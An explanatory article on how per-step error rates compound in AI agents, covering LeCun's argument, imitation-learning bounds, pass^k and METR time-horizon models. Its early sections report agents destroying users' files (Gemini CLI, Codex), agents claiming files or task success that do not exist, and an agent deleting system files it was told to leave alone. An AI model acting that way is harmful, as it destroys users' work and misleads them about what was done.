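# Per-step error rates, hallucination and the reliability of AI agents

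## The argument that small errors multiply over a long task

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is autoregressive, meaning that it computes each new token from all the text before it, including its own earlier output. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model outputs an instruction, such as a command to open a file or look up an order. The software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task ends. This software, which also supplies tools, memory and standing instructions, is called the scaffold or harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, notes that any test of an agent measures the scaffold and model together.

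Most tasks people give agents have many steps. A step is a unit of work that must be right for the task to succeed, such as a tool call, a calculation, or a factual claim that later work relies on. The per-step error rate is the probability that a given step is wrong. Even a low rate can matter a great deal over hundreds of steps, and researchers disagree about where the errors come from. Some think a stable error rate is inherent in how language models generate text, so the models will always fail if a task is long enough. Others trace most failures to causes that developers can remove.

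### How a made-up fact becomes a failed step

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. A reader may notice an invented date in a conversation and ignore it, but an agent builds its next instruction on it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate business software, sorts hallucinations by what the agent makes up. These include ID numbers, names and web addresses that appear nowhere in the record, nonexistent files that the agent reports creating, functions that a service does not offer, and success on tasks that the agent did not complete. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) focuses on calls to unregistered tools, or to real tools with invented arguments, and counts these among the most frequently reported failures in commercial use. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) defines hallucination more widely,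 as any action that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, the history of the task or what the agent currently observes, such as clicking a button that is not on the screen.

Some of these errors are easy to catch, such as an invented tool name, which software can check against the list of real tools before anything runs. A false assumption about the state of the world is more dangerous, because every later command can be sensible in itself. In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had destroyed his files in this way. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* entry, the agent misread a failed attempt to create a folder as a success, then tried to move the files into it one by one. Slashdot explained that because the folder didn't exist, each moved file took the folder's name and overwrote the one before it, so only the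 last file survived. A command to list the folder's contents would have exposed the error.

Newer models can fail in much the same way. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reproduced a statement by Thibault Sottiaux about a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6, running in the coding agent Codex, had deleted users' files. Most often, the model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder by mistake. Missing safeguards also contributed, since the model typically had full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of commands.

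### LeCun's formula and its assumptions

The best-known argument that such failures are unavoidable comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. He presented it in March 2023 at a university debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, under the heading that autoregressive models are "doomed". His slides for a later lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), set it out in a few lines. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

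P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. Training can make e smaller, but for any value above zero, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and he favours systems that plan with an internal model of the world. He was still making the argument in September 2025, when PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reported on another of his talks.

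Nobody disputes the algebra. Whether it describes a real model depends on four assumptions, and each of them is open to doubt.

The formula applies the same error rate to every token, although some tokens matter much more than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose using two rates instead. "Key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, have a substantial error rate, while the rest, which grammar and context largely determine, have a rate close to zero. They estimate that key tokens make up roughly 5% to 10% of a text. Suppose that 90 tokens in an answer of 1,000 are key, that each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the others are never wrong. The answer is then correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if the 1% rate applied to all 1,000 tokens. The result therefore depends strongly on which tokens are counted as possible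 points of failure. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues based their model on other researchers' findings, and they concede that nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark.

The argument also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one point doesn't change the chance of a mistake elsewhere. LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). If errors come in clusters, more answers are free of errors at the same average error rate. For example, if 1% of tokens are wrong but they occur in runs of ten, about 90% of 100-token answers contain no errors. Dependence can also increase the number of errors, if one mistake makes the next more likely.

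The more important assumption for agents is that a model cannot recover from an error. LeCun's slide shows a small tree of correct answers inside a much larger tree of possible ones, and a sequence that leaves the small tree never returns. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes the explicit condition that adding tokens to two different sequences never brings them closer together. This is true in the sense that a model cannot take back a token, but it can write that its last calculation was wrong, redo it and arrive at the right result. Whether the earlier error counts as a failure depends on whether one grades every token or only the outcome.

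Some versions of the argument assume a single acceptable path. LeCun's slide allows for a set of correct answers, but *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), which states the argument more formally, assumes one correct response. Real tasks often permit several good plans, so a grader who compares an agent's actions with one reference plan will count harmless detours as errors and overestimate e. The same paper also points out that the compounding argument shows how a model may fail to carry out a plan while generating text, but gives little evidence about whether the model learned the right plan in training.

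### From error rate to task length

The same algebra applies to an agent's steps, which usually contain many tokens each. Let p be the probability that a step succeeds, so that p = 1 − e with e now the per-step error rate. Under LeCun's assumptions a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. To find the longest task that succeeds with some chosen probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

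H = ln(s) / ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls H the horizon length. The table gives H, rounded to the nearest step, for four levels of accuracy.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | almost zero | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
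| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

For a small error rate e, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage. LeCun uses the formula to argue that long tasks are out of reach. Sinha and colleagues use it to make a more hopeful point, that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a test of short questions but moves the horizon from 69 steps to 138. They use the simplified model only as an illustration, and in their own experiments they found that the error rate rises as a task goes on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures horizons by the time a skilled person would need for the task, which avoids deciding what counts as a step.

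Catching and repairing mistakes also lengthens the horizon. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and a check repairs nine in ten of those errors before the next step, the rate of surviving errors is 1% × 0.1 = 0.1%. The agent moves from the 99% row of the table to the 99.9% row, though the model inside it is no more accurate. The repair must restore the earlier state, which was impossible for Gupta's files once the moves had begun. The check must also leave correct work alone. If it spoils one correct step in a thousand, the surviving error rate roughly doubles and the horizon falls from 693 steps to about 350.

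An agent may also notice a mistake much later. *Faith and Fate* (2023), which LeCun cites on his slide in support of his argument, covers this case. Suppose that at each step a correct state turns wrong with probability e, and a wrong state turns correct again with probability c. After many steps, the chance of being in a correct state settles at c / (c + e). With no recovery, it falls to zero, as in LeCun's formula. If e is 1% and c is 9%, it levels off at 90%, however long the task. The paper gives c / (c + e) as an upper limit, because it assumes only that the chance of recovery is at most c. Even so, at least for tasks in which mistakes can be undone, a modest ability to recover makes the chance of being correct level off instead of falling exponentially to zero.

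### An older result from imitation learning

Robotics researchers had encountered compounding errors more than a decade before LeCun's talk. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. The basic training of a language model is similar, since the model learns to continue text that people have written. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total penalty from errors in imitation learning can grow with the square of the task's length.

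The reason is that the program learns only from situations the expert got into. An expert driver rarely ends up on the grass, so the recordings contain few if any examples of getting back onto the road. After one mistake the program faces a state unlike anything in its training, makes another mistake there, and drifts further away. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. In a task of T steps with a per-step error rate of e, the first error falls on step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). If the program also gets every later step wrong, it makes T − t + 1 errors. Averaging over when the first error occurs, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to e · T² while the error rate is low, but never exceeds T.

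If every step after the first error is also wrong, a program with a 0.1% error rate per step would average about 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the average to about 18.8, nearly four times as many. A program that recovered immediately after each error would average 0.1 wrong steps over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

Recovery therefore changes the growth from quadratic to linear. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost is at most u · T · e, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. Here e is the error rate in the states the program itself reaches, so the program also has to learn what to do after its own mistakes.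 Their method, DAgger, runs the program, collects the expert's choice of action for each state it reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains the program again. It beat earlier methods on the racing game Super Tux Kart and on Super Mario Bros.

Later work has shown that copying an expert does not always lead to the quadratic growth in the 2010 bound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed programs that learn with the logarithmic loss, a measure of error also used to train language models. They obtained linear growth without further questions to the expert, provided the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Their proof assumes that the program can in principle represent the expert's behaviour exactly. If the expert's choices are partly random, growth can still be quadratic unless mistakes are recoverable.

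### Intrinsic and removable causes

These results make the dispute testable by experiment. If the intrinsic hypothesis is right, errors have a cause that developers can't remove by changing what surrounds a model or what happens after its basic training. The per-step error rate then has a minimum, which limits the length of tasks that agents can complete. If the removable hypothesis is right, most errors go away with different grading, training, prompting, tools or task design.

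Some errors may have causes that can be removed. Tests may reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can only raise the score, and developers who train towards such scores will get models that guess. An agent may lack any outside check on its work, as Gemini CLI did when it continued without confirming that the folder existed. A scaffold may have the model review its own output, but with a prompt that does little to help it find mistakes. Errors that remain in the context, the text from which the model continues, may also lead to further errors.

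Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called removing such obstacles "unhobbling" in the essay *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). His examples include letting a model write out its working, giving it tools, and building better scaffolds, and he suggested that a little more training might teach models to correct their own errors. He also cited METR's measurements on a set of agent tasks. The GPT-4 base model solved 5% of them, the version that OpenAI released solved 20%, and later versions with better training, tools and scaffolds solved nearly 40%. All of them started from the same base model, so the 5% was not a fixed limit. But because several things changed at once, it is impossible to tell from this comparison which mattered most.

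Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change one suspected cause at a time. If erasing earlier mistakes from the context lowers the error rate, those mistakes were part of the problem. Data on how success varies with task length can also help. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes comparing how well two curves fit such data: LeCun's formula and a model with a chance of recovery at each step. But a good fit for LeCun's formula would not show that the model itself is flawed, because a missing check can produce a constant error rate just as easily.

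Comparisons across models also need care, because "scale" can mean a model's size, the computation used to train it, or the computation it uses while answering. Newer generations usually differ in training methods too. If errors fall from one generation to the next, that is evidence against a high floor on the error rate, but it does not show which cause of error was removed.

### Measuring whether errors repeat

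An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or keeps failing on the same tasks. Two measures together show this. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k tries. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*, is the share it solves in all k tries.

If an agent has a 75% chance of success each time it tries any task, its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 0.75³, or 42%. If a second agent always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 75%. More attempts, or a vote among several answers, can help the first agent but won't help the second.

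To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes. The estimate for a task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n runs. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks. For a task with three successes in four runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. The estimate of pass@2 is 100%, because any two of the four runs include at least one success.

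Yao and colleagues applied the measure to simulated customer service, in which agents had to follow a company's rules while handling returns and bookings. On the retail tasks, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs and solved about 25% of tasks in all eight of eight runs. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, the agent would have solved only about 2% of them all eight times. It therefore handled some tasks reliably and failed repeatedly on others.

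Current agents solve some tasks inconsistently and fail others every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% all three times. It solved none of another group of 18 tasks in any attempt.

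## METR's task-length data and whether the failure rate is constant

METR has measured how often agents succeed on tasks of very different lengths, which makes its data the best-known test of the compounding argument. The data cover models from GPT-2 (2019) to the leading agents of autumn 2026, so they also provide evidence on whether the risk of failure has fallen from one generation to the next.

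### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times its tasks by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asking them to complete each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. An agent then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test METR introduced in early 2026, has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

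The time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long it can run. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A long task must also be a coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because many agents could split them.

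To turn the passes and fails into a horizon, METR fits a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the length at which the success rate is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls around that point. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.6, it is about a tenth.

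At an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half of its attempts at the tasks with mixed results, about two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved.

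METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Horizons from GPT-2 to the models of late 2026

The table gives METR's estimates for selected models. The first three come from the original 2025 test. The next five come from Time Horizon 1.1 as METR first published it, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a later correction.

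| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
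| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the leading model's horizon doubled about every seven months. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days. If the failure rate per unit of human time limits agents, that rate has fallen by a factor of thousands since GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed floor anywhere near the error rates of early models.

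On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep slopes and so made all the curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, so this inflated their 50% horizons. It also generally lowered the 80% horizons. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

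The estimates have become less certain as the models have improved. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally because there were so few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that appears in the table.

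METR has since added longer tasks. It published its latest evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

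These horizons apply mainly to work that software can check. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and agents did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Horizons are also far shorter on companies' everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with projections based on METR's test. The projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. They are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements of the same models, but a gap that large suggests that an agent's failure rate per hour varies with the kind of work.

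### Ord's half-life model

In May 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a very simple explanation for the way success falls with length on METR's tasks. He took it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that this rate is roughly constant for each agent. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

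S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. This is the law of radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The arithmetic is the same as in LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens, but Ord estimated the rate from data and did not assume that it has a floor.

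If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A constant failure rate would also explain why METR found the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, since halving the failure rate doubles every horizon.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's graphs for six agents and found that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, though his had one adjustable number per agent and METR's had two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had similarly observed that agents seemed to struggle more with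 stringing actions together than with single steps.

But Ord had not formally compared the curves, and he called for someone to do so. He also pointed out that the human results did not fit a constant hazard. People completed about half the tasks that were 1.5 hours long. A constant hazard would then imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

### Hamilton's refit and Ord's change of mind

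Gus Hamilton made the comparison in January 2026. He fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter to Ord's model:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

The parameter λ raises or lowers the hazard rate at every length, and k determines how the rate changes with length. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The rate rises with length if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. With k at 0.6, for example, the hazard rate drops by about 24% each time the length doubles.

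Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones and 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower λ, but k showed no clear trend. On this account, newer models are less likely to fail at every point in a task, but the way their risk changes during the task has stayed much the same.

The result changed Ord's mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A better fit alone would have meant little, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. With k below 1, agents should do worse than his half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones.

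For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard predicts 94% success on one-hour tasks and 6% on 48-hour tasks. A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 predicts 86% and 20%. With the human value of k, success on the 48-hour tasks would be about 31%. Ord thought this left an important gap between agents and people, although Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him. He had expected it to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon only average, but Hamilton's estimate for it was close to those for other agents.

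### Predictions for Claude Opus 4.6

The data for Claude Opus 4.6 allow a sharper comparison of the models. METR's corrected estimates, used in a note on its statistical methods, put the 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.10. The table shows the other values calculated from the 50% horizon under each model. The last two rows use values of k and β that bring the curve close to METR's measured 80% horizon.

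| Model of failure | 80% horizon | Share of 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 51 min | 0.32 | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 0.15 | 37 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.49 | 1 h 11 min | 0.10 | 8 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 1 h 11 min | 0.10 | 20 seconds |

A constant hazard overestimates the 80% horizon by a factor of more than three. Even setting k to 0.6 gives too high an estimate. The older agents were closer to Ord's predicted ratio of 0.32 between the 80% and 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on the original test, a ratio of 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes when METR published its results, a ratio of 0.18.

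Some of the decline may come from the statistical model rather than from newer agents becoming erratic, able to do very long tasks but prone to fail short ones. The log-logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. METR showed how strong this effect is by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. This almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours, but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

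Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A rough correction put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17, which is close to the prediction for k = 0.6. A constant hazard still looks wrong after the correction, but its predicted ratio is off by a factor of two instead of three. METR cautions that the correction is very uncertain.

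The curves differ most at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires. Depending on the curve, the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 ranges from 8 seconds to 10 minutes. Even the two curves that match at 50% and 80% differ by a factor of 2.5 at 99%, and Ord cites a factor of 20 between the Weibull and log-logistic predictions. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, though the log-logistic fits METR's data slightly better. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

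### Why a falling hazard need not mean a safer agent

METR's data record whether an agent passed or failed a whole task, not when it went wrong. The hazard rate "as the task goes on" is therefore inferred by comparing success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks. A value of k below 1 seems to suggest that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it proceeds, perhaps because it has understood the task or repaired its early mistakes, but the data can't establish this.

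The same pattern can arise from averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The hazard rate is constant within each kind. The average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 56% on two-hour tasks, 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. When the two kinds are averaged, the risk of failure appears to fall from 28% in the first hour to 7% in the ninth, because by then the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks and almost every surviving attempt is at an easy one.

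In this example the 50% horizon is about 2.6 hours and the 80% horizon is about 38 minutes. The ratio is 0.24, almost the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fitting a Weibull curve through the two horizons gives a k of about 0.8, even though no agent in the example becomes less likely to fail as it works or recovers from any error.

Ord noted this effect in a footnote to his original paper, writing that the hazard could be constant for every task without appearing constant in the average. METR's figures for GPT-5 make this explanation plausible, since within a narrow band of task lengths the agent always passed a third of the tasks and always failed another third. METR's human curve combines workers of different ability, which could likewise explain some of the low human k.

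A second complication is that long tasks may be harder as well as longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the systems was nearly flat across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly outside that range. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

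The flat stretch does not fit a constant hazard per minute of human time. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks. The flat stretch also shows how a low k could arise for reasons unrelated to an agent's behaviour during a task. If METR's 30-minute tasks are barely harder for an agent than its two-minute tasks, the measured risk per minute will fall over that range.

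### Task length as a difficulty score

Jacob Hilton proposed a model in which failures do not accumulate at all. In Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a longer task is harder because it is more likely to contain one especially difficult subtask. The idea resembles chess ratings, in which the outcome of a game depends on the strengths of the two players. Give each task a number n_T, proportional to its length, and each model a number n_M. To decide whether the model succeeds, draw n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the model. The model succeeds if the highest number overall is one of its own. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so

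P(success) = n_M / (n_M + n_T).

This is METR's log-logistic curve with β equal to 1. Hilton checked the prediction against METR's original fits and found β between 0.71 and 1.13 for the AI models, including 0.82 for GPT-4o and 1.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most were slightly below 1, as expected if the measured task lengths are noisy. For people, β was 0.56. A β of 1 also implies that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR measured that ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the ratio for Opus 4.6 is much lower.

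The three accounts differ little near the middle of the curve. On tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon, a constant hazard predicts 25% success, Hilton's model 33%, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 35%. Distinguishing the last two would require very many tasks of the right length, yet they suggest different remedies. If failures come from one subtask the model can't do, the agent needs a new skill or tool, and checking the other steps will not help much. Checks throughout the task should help a great deal if failures come from slips that could happen anywhere.

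Hilton acknowledged that the simple constant-hazard model ignores recovery from small errors, and that his own simple model ignores failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. He thought the ideal model would include both the number and the difficulty of subtasks, but that the data were too noisy to fit it. Ord replied that his constant-hazard model was a null hypothesis for other models to beat, and that he expected one would.

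METR has since tested a range of curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. This agrees with Hilton, who expected the slope to be similar across models, and with Hamilton's finding that k shows no clear trend. The Weibull curve and several other log-logistic fits did less well than the shared-slope curve and about as well as one another.

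One of those fits capped success at 99.5% however easy the task, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The capped curve predicted results about as well as the uncapped one, so METR's data don't show whether there is a minimum failure rate of 0.5% per task.

The choice among reasonable curves changes Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The choice of tasks matters more. Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, lowered the model's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

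### Results on other sets of tasks

Two studies from 2026 looked at how success changes with length on tasks outside METR's collection. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long they take a human, from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten open models three times on each task with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 attempts. They scored the weighted share of subtasks done correctly, because agents often complete part of a long task.

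In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Tasks of every length had between three and six subtasks, so a subtask in the longest group represented far more human work than one in the shortest. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, the score should have fallen steeply in both fields. It probably stayed nearly flat in document processing because human time is a poor guide to how hard that work is for an agent. A program that can merge two small tables can usually merge much larger ones, while a person would need much longer.

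Khanal and colleagues also argue that errors cluster, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. They found that the strongest models had the highest rate of what they call meltdowns, in which an agent starts using its tools without a coherent pattern. They attribute this rate, which reached 19%, to the more ambitious plans that these models attempt. Adding memory to the scaffold didn't improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, and it lowered some of them.

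In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues deliberately lengthened tasks, which separates length from the choice of task better than METR's data do. They started with tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and either inserted steps that no agent could skip or joined several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

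Success stayed fairly stable or declined gently as the first subtasks were added, then dropped sharply. Under a constant hazard, each added subtask would remove the same fraction of the remaining successes, so this pattern suggests that the hazard rises with length, the opposite of Hamilton's result. The drop came very early on website tasks and later on operating system and database tasks. Possible causes include context overflow and self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier ones. But joining tasks also creates extra work, such as keeping track of several goals, so the longer versions may have been harder per step.

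Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the failed runs by cause. Its labels agreed strongly with a human's on a sample of 40. Planning errors, limited memory and forgetting earlier instructions accounted for a substantial share of failures. In one example, an agent told to leave system files alone later deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. The researchers conclude that stronger base models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and recommend checking plans during execution and repeating important constraints. They tested models from 2025 and did not try these remedies, so their results suggest which causes of failure might be removable but don't show how much removing them would help.

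In the available evidence, the hazard rate appears to fall with length on METR's tasks and rise on deliberately extended tasks, while length has almost no effect in document processing. A constant rate with independent errors is still a useful baseline for measuring these departures, but no study has confirmed it as a general law. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on them.

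Chen and colleagues also consider it unresolved how much an agent's performance on long tasks depends on the model and how much on its scaffold. They report a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. If so, improving the scaffold could lower the measured hazard rate. The effect is not always large. When METR moved to new testing software with a somewhat different scaffold, it ran three models on the new tasks in both setups, and their horizons hardly changed. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes in the old setup and 119 in the new one.

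## A running sum over thousands of steps: errors that breed errors

METR's pass-or-fail data can't show whether an agent's error rate changes during a task. Sinha and colleagues could observe this because they designed a task in which every step has one right answer that a program can check.

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate failures of planning, which means deciding which steps to take and in what order, from failures of execution, which means carrying them out. An agent booking a flight makes a planning error if it never compares baggage allowances, and an execution error if it sets out to compare them but misreads the ninth one. Some researchers had concluded from failures on lengthened puzzles that language models cannot reason. Sinha and colleagues objected that the models in those tests followed the right plan for many steps before going wrong, which looks more like poor execution.

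### The task

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their values, adds them to a running total and replies with the new total. The dictionary provides all the necessary knowledge and the words provide the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

The table shows three turns, using values from the paper's sample prompt and an invented slip of ten in turn 2.

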